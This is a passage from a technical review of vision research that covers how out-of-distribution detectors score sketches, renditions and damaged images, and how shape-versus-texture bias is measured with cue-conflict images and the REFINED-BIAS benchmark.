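When the known classes are shown as sketches or renditions, every detector scores below 50%. KNN's 26.3% means that a random sketch of a known class gets a lower score than a random photograph of a new class about 74% of the time. Any threshold that rejects most of the photographs of new classes will therefore reject even more of the sketches. When the known classes are shown as damaged photographs, five detectors score slightly above 50% and four score below.

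Sketches and renditions change much more than texture. A sketch usually loses the object's colour and background and simplifies its contours, and a toy horse has different proportions from a real one. These results therefore show that the detectors respond to changes in appearance, but not how much of the response is due to texture.

### Are the detectors only catching mistakes?

Classifiers often mislabel sketches and renditions, so a low score might be a sensible warning of a mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore tested detectors only on images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then measured the share of correctly labelled images it rejected. Maximum softmax probability rejected 18% of ordinary photographs, 42% of renditions and 54% of damaged photographs. For ViM the figures were 22%, 69% and 85%. All seven detectors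 in the test rejected a larger share of the altered images than of the ordinary ones, so classifier mistakes cannot fully explain the low scores.

The softmax baseline was also the best of the nine detectors at failure detection in all five of Yang and colleagues' comparisons. On ordinary photographs against ImageNet-OOD, it scored 86.9% and maximum logit scored 84.1%, although maximum logit was slightly better at new-class detection.

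To explain this reversal, they split the known-class images by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. For the correctly labelled images, maximum logit did no better than the baseline against new classes (86.3%, compared with 86.9% for the baseline). Its advantage came from the mislabelled images, which it ranked above new objects 61.8% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the baseline. Giving these images higher scores improves results on new-class detection, but makes things worse for someone trying to stop wrong answers.

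### Matched distances, an ostrich and untrained networks

Another possible explanation is that renditions are further from ordinary photographs than ImageNet-OOD images are. Yang and colleagues measured this distance with a separate network trained without labels on a different collection of photographs. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, according to each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1K image. They then used a ResNet-50 to compute each group's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. A high AUROC means that the detector flags the group, whether or not it should.

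At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged renditions more readily than new objects. Straight lines fitted to energy's results started at about 86% for renditions and 77% for new classes. For maximum softmax probability, the difference between the two starting points was not statistically significant. Matching on distance gives better evidence than the raw AUROCs, but it removes only the differences that the separate network detects. If that network is largely insensitive to brushstrokes, the measured distance understates how unusual a painting is.

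They also give the example of a single ostrich photograph. A ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and three newer detectors (energy, ViM and ReAct) scored it above more than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in, the label was still correct and the confidence was 98%, higher than for 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. But energy now scored the ostrich above only 83.7% of those images, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. One picture proves little about detectors in general, but it shows that a detector's score can fall substantially while the object, the label and nearly all of the confidence stay the same.

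The last check applied the detectors to networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so the detectors should not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They did not separate ImageNet-OOD from ordinary photographs, but they did separate the altered images. They tended to flag blurred photographs as unfamiliar and to score noisy photographs and renditions as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Blur and noise evidently change simple image statistics that affect the scores even in an untrained network.

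Trained networks tend to flag renditions as out-of-distribution, although scores based on simple statistics alone should mark them as familiar. This tendency therefore probably comes from features that the networks learned in training.

### When the size of the class shift matters most

Long and colleagues reached an apparently different conclusion with IS-OOD, their grid of ImageNet-21K images graded by class shift and appearance shift. They ran eight detectors on one ResNet-50, comparing each cell of the grid with the ordinary ImageNet-1K test images. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest class shift to the largest, but changed much less with appearance shift.

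The paper summarises each detector by its sensitivity, the slope of the best straight line through the AUROCs at the eight levels. The table gives this slope in points of AUROC per level, with a sign added to show whether AUROC rises or falls. Syn-IS is the paper's set of generated images. ODIN and DICE are variants of the output-based scores, GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and RankFeat removes the strongest component of the features.

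| Detector | Class, ImageNet-21K | Appearance, ImageNet-21K | Class, Syn-IS | Appearance, Syn-IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | +2.96 | −0.13 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
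| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

The slope of −1.95 for appearance amounts to a fall of about 14 points over seven steps. Long and colleagues describe this effect as small, but it is small only compared with the effect of class, which is a rise of about 39 points for the same detector. Surprisingly, an unusual appearance generally makes a new class in ImageNet-21K slightly harder to detect, perhaps because it interferes with the features that reveal the class.

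On the generated images, by contrast, five of the eight detectors flag images more readily as the style becomes more extreme, as in papercut or constructivist pictures. For Mahalanobis, one step of appearance shift raises AUROC slightly more than one step of class shift. The class slopes are mostly smaller than before because the detectors already do better at low levels of class shift. Long and colleagues attribute this to the traces that generated images share.

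### How both findings can hold

The two studies compare different groups of images. Suppose a detector gives typical scores of 10 to a photograph of a horse, 8 to a photograph of a tapir, 7 to a sketch of a horse and 4 to a photograph of an anvil. The anvil is easier than the tapir to distinguish from the photographed horse, so AUROC rises with class shift. But the sketched horse scores below the tapir, so in Yang and colleagues' comparison the detector wrongly flags the horse before the tapir. IS-OOD cannot reveal this mistake because all its known-class images are ordinary photographs.

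The datasets also differ in their range of appearance. ImageNet-21K consists mostly of the same kind of web photographs as ImageNet-1K, and Long and colleagues note that it lacks drastic changes of style, whereas every image in ImageNet-Sketch differs drastically in style from those photographs. When Long and colleagues generated images with drastic styles, the response to appearance became positive for most detectors, which brings their results closer to those of Yang and colleagues.

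The comparison also depends on how shift is measured. LAID measures class and appearance in separate halves of CLIP's features, each with its own scale, so a step on one scale may not be equal to a step on the other. The slopes of 5.59 and 1.95 therefore show which range of images changed the detector's output more, and dividing the levels differently would change their ratio. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking sketches directly against new objects, but their result depends on which sketches and new objects they chose.

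Long and colleagues get one figure per level of appearance by averaging over the levels of class shift, leaving out cells with too few images. This further complicates interpretation because, at the highest level of appearance, the four cells with the least class shift have 0, 4, 29 and 174 images.

Suppose that a detector's AUROC is 50%, plus 5 points per class level and minus 3 per appearance level. At the lowest appearance level, the average over all eight class levels is 69.5%. At the highest, if only class levels 5 to 8 have enough images, the average is 58.5%. The average falls by 11 points, although AUROC falls by 21 within each class level that has enough images at every appearance level. Missing combinations can therefore hide part of a fall but are unlikely to hide a rise, so averaging alone does not explain why seven of the eight detectors showed no positive response to style in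 ImageNet-21K. The narrow range of styles is a better explanation.

Yang and colleagues' comparison is the more relevant of the two for a test of texture shift because it includes known objects with a changed appearance. The IS-OOD results are still useful because they show that most detectors do respond to class, and respond strongly when the new objects are very different from the known ones.

### Scoring the answer and the rejection together

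Wang and colleagues tested detectors with a ResNet-50 classifier on their own benchmark, which takes its new classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark and its changes of appearance from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. On renditions, where flagging an image counted as a success, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 80.5% and energy had 87.0%. Both had 75.0% on the harder set of new classes, and energy was slightly worse on the easier set. Using energy instead of maximum softmax probability therefore improved the detection of unusual styles by 6.5 points but did not improve the detection of new classes. The results for new classes are less certain because the Semantic Shift Benchmark contains many known objects.

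Outlier exposure was almost perfect on CIFAR-10 but disappointing at this scale. With scene photographs as the extra training images, it raised the AUROC for ImageNet's new classes by at most about 2 points over ordinary training, and lowered it for new classes of birds, cars and aircraft. With a large general collection of photographs, it lowered the AUROC by 1 to 2.5 points for ImageNet's new classes and by 9 to 16 points for birds, cars and aircraft. Wang and colleagues point out that extra images similar to the test images are hard to find for a large benchmark with many kinds of shift.

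Because one would rather have a correct answer on a rendition than a rejection, they also propose a measure called outlier-aware accuracy (OAA). At a given threshold,

OAA = (A + R) / N

where A is the number of accepted images with a correct label, R is the number of rejected OOD images with a wrong label, and N is the number of all test images. "OOD" here covers both new classes and known classes with a changed appearance. Every label is wrong for a new class, so rejecting a new object always counts as correct. Rejecting a changed image of a known class counts only if the classifier had mislabelled it.

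Here is an invented test with 100 images and the ten-animal classifier:

| Images | Accepted, right label | Accepted, wrong label | Rejected, right label | Rejected, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary photographs | 45 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 with a changed texture | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 20 of new animals | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

A is 45 + 12 = 57 and R is 6 + 15 = 21, so the OAA is 78%. The eight brick horses that the classifier recognised but the detector rejected count against the system. Accepting everything would give an OAA of 67%, from the 67 correct labels. Rejecting everything would give 30%, from the 10 mislabelled horses and the 20 new animals. The best threshold lies in between. Oddly, rejecting the ordinary photograph that the system mislabelled does not raise the OAA, even though it usefully stopped a wrong answer.

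Averaged over all thresholds, OAA was 66.1% for maximum softmax probability, 65.8% for maximum logit and 65.5% for energy. This reverses their AUROC ranking on renditions. Maximum softmax probability also scored highest with each of the other two training methods in this comparison. The gaps are too small to support a strong preference, and the average includes thresholds that nobody would use. But energy's six-point advantage on renditions disappears when rejecting a correct answer counts as an error.

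### Adding altered images to the known classes

Running the same test twice, the second time with altered images added to the known classes, is a simple way to see how much appearance matters. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) reports results for ten detectors on two vision transformers, one of which learned its features without labels. The first test used ordinary ImageNet-1K images for the known classes. The second added ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes. Both tests used the same five sets of new classes.

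The mean AUROC fell for every detector on both networks, by 10 to 15 points in 19 of the 20 combinations and by 27 in the other. On NINCO, whose labels are clean, the energy detector's AUROC fell from 79.2% to 63.5% on the first network. If half of the known-class images in the second test came from the added sets, the AUROC for those images alone must have been about 48%, since 63.5 is roughly halfway between 48 and 79.2. That would agree well with the ImageNet-OOD experiments, although they used older convolutional networks.

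Dai and colleagues blame simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on whichever cue is easiest to learn. Their example is a picture of a dog in the sea with a shark. An ordinary classifier concentrates on the dog and labels the image with 52.9% confidence, ignoring the odd surroundings. Their method, OCO, works in three steps:

1. An attention module divides the image's features into six "slots", which tend to cover different objects or parts.
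2. The classifier labels each slot separately.
3. The detector checks whether that combination of labels occurred in the training images, and uses a different score for single labels, familiar combinations and unfamiliar ones.

For the dog and the shark, this lowers the confidence to 20.8%.

OCO had the best mean AUROC in both tests, but it too did worse on altered images, falling from 86.0% to 73.2% on one network and from 87.8% to 77.4% on the other. Energy fell by about 14 points on each. OCO's advantage comes mainly from higher scores on unaltered images and only partly from a smaller drop.

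Some of the improvement comes from training rather than from the combinations of labels. On a 200-class version of the test with altered images, AUROC rose from 64.7% to 67.7% when training required the slots to reconstruct the image's features, and adding the new scores raised it to 69.6%. None of this measures reliance on texture, because the easy cue in the example is a recognisable part of a dog.

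### Shifting both sides, and using a real camera

In the experiments mentioned earlier for Textures, Lee and colleagues damaged both the ImageNet and the new-class images, so detectors could not succeed by flagging damage. Averaged over five sets of new classes, maximum softmax probability fell from 86.9% on clean images to 72.8% on damaged ones, energy from 85.5% to 76.2%, and KNN from 75.9% to 37.8%. GradNorm improved from 57.3% to 77.4%, so a ranking of detectors on clean images is weak evidence of their ranking on damaged ones.

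How far the distance-based methods fall also depends on the network. ViM fell to 30.3% on ImageNet, but only from 75.6% to 62.9% on CIFAR-100, where the network had trained on digitally altered images. A softmax score on CLIP dropped from 96.4% to 81.4%, still higher than any of the older detectors scored on damaged images with the main ImageNet network. CLIP trained on a far larger and more varied set of images, so many kinds of damage may differ less from its training data.

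All of these alterations are digital or artistic. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used a camera instead. They displayed 2,000 ordinary photographs on a screen in a dark room and rephotographed them with the lights on or off and at different sensitivity, shutter and aperture settings. The resulting 202,000 images kept their original classes, though some were too dark or too bright to recognise.

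Three detectors, including ViM and maximum softmax probability, clearly separated the original photographs from the Textures dataset, but scores for the new photographs spanned the whole range between the two. No single label would suit all the new photographs, so Baek and colleagues favour the labelling rule of failure detection. A detector can give a familiar object under poor lighting a score similar to that of a close-up of an unknown surface.

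### Telling one kind of shift from another

If a brick-textured horse and a tapir both score 0.6, no threshold can accept one and reject the other. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* generalizes this argument. Unless a score determines the image almost completely, some different distributions of images produce exactly the same distribution of scores, and no test based on the score alone can tell those image distributions apart.

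The same paper tested this in practice with CIFAR-10 as the training set and five kinds of OOD image: adversarially altered photographs, mirrored photographs, photographs with 20% of the pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. A small network was then used to identify the kind of shift from a detector's score. It was right 43% of the time with energy and 50% with Mahalanobis, compared with 20% for random guessing. With ImageNet as the training set and five other kinds of shift, it was right 23% of the time with energy and 19% with Mahalanobis.

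The paper's alternative, DISC, uses a diffusion model that has learned to remove noise from images of the training distribution. It adds noise to a test image at several strengths, removes it with the model, and compares the images before and after. The comparisons cover pixels, larger structures, perceived similarity, and statistics of texture and spatial frequency, and they produce a long list of numbers instead of a single score. On ImageNet, the small network identified the kind of shift from this list 62% of the time, compared with 34% for the combined scores of all the ordinary detectors. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 71.3% and 70.8%, so much of the benefit there came from having more than one number.

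The small network had labelled examples of every kind of shift, which a deployed system usually lacks. Each kind was also a separate dataset or alteration, and a handwritten digit differs from a photograph in almost every respect. Telling digits from butterflies is much easier than telling a change of texture from a change of class when everything else is the same. DISC's separate texture statistics make it a reasonable candidate for the harder task, but these experiments do not test whether it can do it.

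### Early and late layers

Detectors can also get extra information from the network's earlier layers. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded its strongest responses at four depths. Images of the other six classes produced nearly the same early responses as the known classes and diverged only in later layers. Photographs of house numbers, which differ in low-level appearance, produced different responses even in the early layers. This suggests that a detector using late layers will respond more to class and less to appearance than one using early layers.

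Whether early or late layers are more reliable depends on how the image is damaged. Lee and colleagues found that noise reduced the separation between known and new classes most in the late layers, while loss of focus reduced it most in the early layers. Single-layer detectors sometimes beat their method, which averages several layers, but failed badly under other kinds of damage.

On undamaged images, Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that the last layer was usually the best single choice across seven families of networks. Adding a few earlier layers consistently helped CLIP but hardly changed the results for transformers trained with ordinary labels. They attribute this difference to CLIP's layers containing more varied information while still mostly agreeing on the top class. They choose the layers without any OOD images, picking the combination whose scores on known classes are most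 concentrated. Since the images used for this choice are unaltered, the combination could include early layers that react badly to a new texture. The large gain on Textures reported earlier does not rule this out, because a detector can do well on Textures by responding to unusual surfaces.

### Texture by itself

None of these experiments changes the texture of known objects while keeping their shape and everything else fixed. Syn-IS comes closest, with styles such as stained glass and paper quilling. But its generator creates a new object for each picture, often with different colours and contours, so there is no original picture to compare scores with.

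The most direct evidence about texture is a small observation by Yang and colleagues. From each of four datasets, they displayed the 12 images with the largest disagreement among those that ViM scored as unfamiliar and maximum softmax probability scored as familiar. Many looked like textures, whereas the corresponding images for ASH-B tended to contain text. The texture pattern fits with ViM's very high AUROC on the Textures dataset and its poor results on sketches, and it makes ViM a likely candidate to reject a brick-textured horse that the classifier still recognises. But it is only a visual impression from a few extreme cases on one ResNet-50.

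The two-by-two test with stylized photographs, described earlier, would isolate texture better. A tester could also use its images to compare the detector's scores for stylized ImageNet-1K photographs that the classifier still labels correctly with its scores for ImageNet-OOD photographs that keep their original texture. An AUROC below 50% would mean that the detector tends to rank familiar objects with new textures as more out-of-distribution than new objects.

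## Scoring texture against shape with conflicting cues

Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a horse with elephant skin. They let researchers measure how often a model classifies by shape and how often by texture. A horse with a brick pattern doesn't qualify because the pattern doesn't belong to another class of animal.

### The 1,280 images

Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and the 48 texture photographs described earlier. Both sets cover the same 16 categories: five kinds of animal (bears, birds, cats, dogs and elephants) and eleven kinds of man-made object, such as bottles, clocks, ovens and trucks. They kept only photographs that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. If a network cannot recognise a clock texture by itself, its failure to answer "clock"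 when the cues conflict is not evidence that it favours shape over texture.

Style transfer could have combined the two sets in 7,680 ways. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, so that one person could see them all in a session. The score excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, since their cues don't conflict.

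One example is an image of a tabby cat with elephant skin, made by style transfer. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability. For the altered image, its top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

Ten people classified the same images as the networks, under the laboratory procedure described earlier. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds, but the stated session length of 47 minutes fits 200.) The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers mapped those classes to the 16 categories; for example, "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

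A simpler test is to remove texture altogether. Geirhos and colleagues tried this with black silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people on both. But such pictures look unlike anything in the training set, and the networks may have done badly for that reason. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, which reduces this problem.

### The formula and the first results

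The score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

Shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Shape bias is N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture), where N_shape is the number of images for which the model's answer matches the shape's category and N_texture is the number for which it matches the texture's category. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 22.3% for ResNet-50, with 67.3% of answers matching one of the two cues. On 1,200 images, that is about 180 shape answers, 628 texture answers and 392 answers that match neither, and 180 / (180 + 628) = 22.3%.

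The 392 answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, such as "truck" for a cat with elephant skin, are excluded because they don't show which cue the network relies on more. Counting them as "not shape" would lower the shape score of any network that often gives such answers, making its errors look like a bias toward texture.

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a score near 50% can mean that a network uses both cues about equally or that it can hardly use either. A program that picked one of the 16 categories at random, for example, would score about 50% because it would match the shape and the texture equally often.

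In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored much lower, with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as the original group had. Those told to ignore the shape still had a shape bias of roughly 70%, according to Gavrikov and colleagues, so people find it hard to answer by texture even when they try.

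### Transformers, CLIP and models that take instructions

Gavrikov and colleagues ran the test on newer models, including vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. They gave the vision-language models the 16 categories as a multiple-choice question. The table shows some of their results, converted into shares of all images, next to the usual score.

| Model | Answered by shape | Answered by texture | Shape bias |
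|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 52% | 22.3% |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | 29% | 35% | 45.4% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 15% | 57% | 20.8% |
| CLIP with a transformer, ViT-L/14 | 49% | 32% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4V | 33% | 36% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 53% | 30% | 64.1% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 61% | 28% | 68.3% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 53% | 19% | 73.8% |

Training with text does not guarantee a preference for shape, since CLIP with a convolutional network had a slightly lower shape bias than an ordinary ResNet-50. Further training can also remove the preference. One CLIP transformer's shape bias dropped from 59.8% to 32.1% after further training on ImageNet labels. GPT-4V's score is hard to interpret because the model refused to answer about 10% of the questions. All these vision-language models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

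*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape-bias score of 87%, the highest for a conventional classifier in this group of papers. The classifier was trained first on about four billion images and then on ImageNet, so ImageNet training does not always produce a strong texture bias.

Gavrikov and colleagues also tested whether instructions could change a model's preference. They replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture" in place of "shape", and they used a language model to search for more effective wordings. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, changing only the wording moved the shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often the model named one of the two cues. Its neutral score was 68.3%, so prompts could push it much further towards texture than towards shape. The search used the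 test images, so the prompts it found may not work as well on other images.

Changing the image had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. In another model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, adding noise raised the shape bias to as much as 89.5%, and shuffling small patches of the image lowered it to 8.4%. But these changes work by destroying one of the cues, whereas a prompt leaves both in the image.

### Results from 2026

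Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, ran the test on dozens of networks and got 22.2% for ResNet-50, very close to the original result. They got 26.4% for AlexNet, compared with 42.9% in 2018, and 11.3% for VGG-16, compared with 17.2%. The studies may have used differently trained copies of these networks, so one copy's score may not apply to every network of the same design.

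In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network with different mixtures of two goals, choosing the right label and modelling what images look like. Shape bias came closest to the human level with a mixture of the two goals rather than either one alone. Earlier work had reported human-like shape bias in image generators used as classifiers. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wolff and others in which just blurring the images shown to an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the generators' advantage.

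Other 2026 papers apply the test to smaller networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* uses a TinyImageNet version, on which ordinary classifiers mostly followed texture and language-guided ones relied markedly more on shape. *The Shape of Events* trains networks to rely on edges and compares versions of ResNet-34, VGG-16 and ConvNeXt on the original 16 categories.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the formula is the same. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) computes shape bias for each category and reports the median. If three categories had scores of 10%, 20% and 90%, the median would be 20% and the mean 40%.

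### Texture in the background

The photographs of objects have white backgrounds, but style transfer covers the whole picture, so the area around the cat also gets elephant skin. Burgert and colleagues object that this gives texture an unfair advantage. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from all positions, so they collect evidence for the elephant from the whole picture but evidence for the cat's shape only from the part the cat occupies.

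Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with a version of the images that has texture only inside the object. Across 86 networks, removing the background texture consistently and substantially raised the shape bias. The increase was about as large as the one from training a network on stylized images. (Their version of the score also corrects for how well a network recognises shapes.)

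This is good evidence that the amount of texture in the picture affects the score. It does not show that the original preference came entirely from the background, because a clean background also makes the object's outline easier to see. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar effect with filled silhouettes, which also had white backgrounds. The networks still preferred texture, but less strongly.

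### Contours and colours inside the textures

Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture cues carry colours and small contours as well as texture. In their example, a boat with the texture of chairs contains recognisable pieces of chairs.

This problem is worse for the eleven man-made categories, because their texture photographs often show many whole objects side by side. If a network labels an image "bottle" because of a small bottle in the pattern, the label counts as a texture answer, even though the network may have recognised the bottle by its shape.

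Kim and colleagues looked for such leakage by comparing accuracy across categories. If the shape cue measured shape well, networks should recognise the same categories best from the shape cue, edge drawings and silhouettes. The match was good for edge drawings but poor for silhouettes, so the shape cue seems to consist mainly of local contours rather than the overall outline. Accuracy on the texture cues was also related to accuracy on the shape pictures, which suggests that some shape remains in the textures.

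No comparable experiment isolates the effect of colour. People and networks recognised the grey photographs about as well as coloured ones, but the grey photographs had their normal texture. Colour could matter more when shape and texture disagree.

### Cues of unequal strength

A fair cue-conflict test needs a shape and a texture that are about equally easy to recognise, and style transfer cannot guarantee this. Kim and colleagues show an image of a keyboard with elephant texture in which the keyboard has almost disappeared. They also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures.

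If people cannot tell that a pattern comes from an oven, they cannot answer "oven", however much attention they pay to texture. Some of the human score of 95.9% may therefore reflect textures that are hard to name. Selecting source photographs that networks recognise did not prevent this, because style transfer can make a cue unclear.

### Icons on the response screen

People answered by clicking on icons of the 16 categories, which showed outlines but not surfaces. Burgert and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged people to match the shape in the image to an icon, especially when they were unsure. The networks had no such hint. In Burgert and colleagues' own experiment, which used photographs with one kind of information removed, participants chose from an alphabetical list of written names.

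The icons probably do not explain most of the difference between people and networks. When people saw the texture photographs alone, they classified nearly all of them correctly on the same kind of screen, so the icons did not stop them from answering by texture. The icons could still have an effect of a few percentage points. Repeating the cue-conflict experiment with written names would show how large the effect is, but Burgert and colleagues did not include cue-conflict images in their study.

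### What a ratio leaves out

Suppose one network answers 8% of the images by shape and 2% by texture, and another answers 80% by shape and 20% by texture. Both have a shape bias of 80%, as Kim and colleagues point out, although the second recognises ten times as many shapes. Among the vision-language models, InstructBLIP has a higher shape bias than InternVL-Chat (73.8% compared with 68.3%) even though it names the shape in fewer images (53% compared with 61%), because it also names fewer textures.

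A network's shape bias can rise while its accuracy falls. Kim and colleagues observed this when they stored the weights of several ResNets with less and less numerical precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Part of the reason may be that the less precise networks guess more, and guessing moves a score of 22% towards 50%.

Doshi and colleagues therefore measure a network's use of shape without setting it against texture. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network cannot identify both animals from the pieces alone, so it gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly. Guessing among the nine animals in the test would achieve this about 1% of the time.

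A ResNet-50 succeeded on 17% of the pairs, an ordinary vision transformer on 24%, and SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained with text, on 78%. The two transformers differ by less than two points in ImageNet accuracy. BagNets, which only use small patches, scored between 1% and 6%, so the edges where pieces meet are not enough to find the answer. Training on stylized images, which greatly raises shape bias, made little or no difference to this score. Across the 86 networks, shape bias and this score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts.

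### Sixteen answers instead of 1,000

An ImageNet network's top-ranked class for a cue-conflict image may lie outside the 16 categories. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. If only cats and dogs are allowed, the test counts the network as recognising a cat, even though it ranked "rabbit" higher.

Networks seem to recognise both cues more often when the list of classes is restricted. On average across Kim and colleagues' convolutional networks, the first choice among all 1,000 classes matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, these figures rose to 20% and 30%.

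The effect on a particular network's shape bias can be much smaller. Restricting the list from all 1,000 classes raised ResNet-50's score to 22%, from 18% in one of the paper's tables and 19% in another. But for a ResNet-50 with the strongest version of adversarial training (training on images with small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes), the restriction lowered the score from 90% to 74%. Both scores moved towards 50%, as expected if some of the additional answers are close to guesses.

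Restricting the networks to 16 classes makes sense for comparing them with people, who had the same 16 options and could not have chosen among 1,000 classes in a second and a half. The full list is better for finding out what a network would answer in normal use.

### REFINED-BIAS: one cue per image

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, uses images that each contain only one cue, so the cues never conflict. It has 20 classes of 300 images each, or 6,000 images in total. Ten classes are for shape (such as clock, hourglass and iPod) and ten are for texture (such as strawberry, brain coral, cheetah and dishrag).

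To make a shape image, a program finds the object in a photograph, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranges them. People then remove images in which the cue is unclear or the program has misidentified the object's outline.

Each image's score is 1 divided by the correct class's rank in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. An image scores 1 if the correct class ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth. The network's shape sensitivity is the average score, or *mean reciprocal rank*, over the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is the average over the texture images.

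For example, suppose that a network ranks the correct class 1st, 1st, 2nd and 10th on four shape images, and 1st, 4th, 5th and 20th on four texture images. Then

Shape sensitivity = (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.65

Texture sensitivity = (1 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.375

Shape preference = 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.375) = 63%

Another network whose ranks are all ten times worse (10th, 10th, 20th and so on) would have sensitivities of 0.065 and 0.0375, but its shape preference would still be 63%. The new preference score therefore has the same weakness as the old one. The improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities separately.

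### How people and networks did on it

Kim and colleagues compared the two image sets using 66 participants for REFINED-BIAS and 22 for the cue-conflict images. They measured agreement among participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when people agree no more often than by chance.

| | REFINED-BIAS | Cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on shape | 0.98 | 0.73 |
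| Agreement on texture | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Correct answers for shape | 99% | 78% |
| Correct answers for texture | 87% | 42% |

The new images are clearly easier to identify, but some of the difference comes from the task, because people had to name two things in each cue-conflict image and only one in each new image. The new texture classes also have more distinctive surfaces than boats or ovens.

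For ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The sensitivities in their tables, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50, but either way the network no longer seems to favour texture. The test can still detect a strong preference, as it did for BagNet-9, which cannot use large shapes. That network had a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72, giving a texture preference of 0.93.

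Among 32 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues. The ordinary network was 76.1% accurate. One trained with a more elaborate procedure reached 80.3%, with a shape sensitivity of 0.75 and a texture sensitivity of 0.74. Kim and colleagues conclude that good performance comes from using both cues.

The correlation does not show that the cause runs in that direction. Both sensitivities measure how well a network recognises ImageNet classes in altered pictures, so a network that is generally better at recognising those classes will probably do better on both. The pattern also depends on keeping the network design fixed. Across different convolutional networks, the more accurate ones tended to have higher shape sensitivity but lower texture sensitivity. For example, BagNet-33, with 64.2% accuracy, had sensitivities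 of 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture, while ResNet-152, with 78.3% accuracy, had 0.64 and 0.52. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the more accurate networks combine information from larger areas of the image.

Adversarial training can raise a network's shape score on one test and lower it on another. With the strongest version, ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 74%, but on REFINED-BIAS its shape sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and its texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.50. Guessing could not have raised the shape bias above 50%, so these networks do seem to follow shape more often when the cues conflict. But Doshi and colleagues found no improvement from adversarial training on their rearranged pictures. A network can evidently follow shape more often in a conflict without being better at recognising shapes.

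### Limits and hand-picked classes

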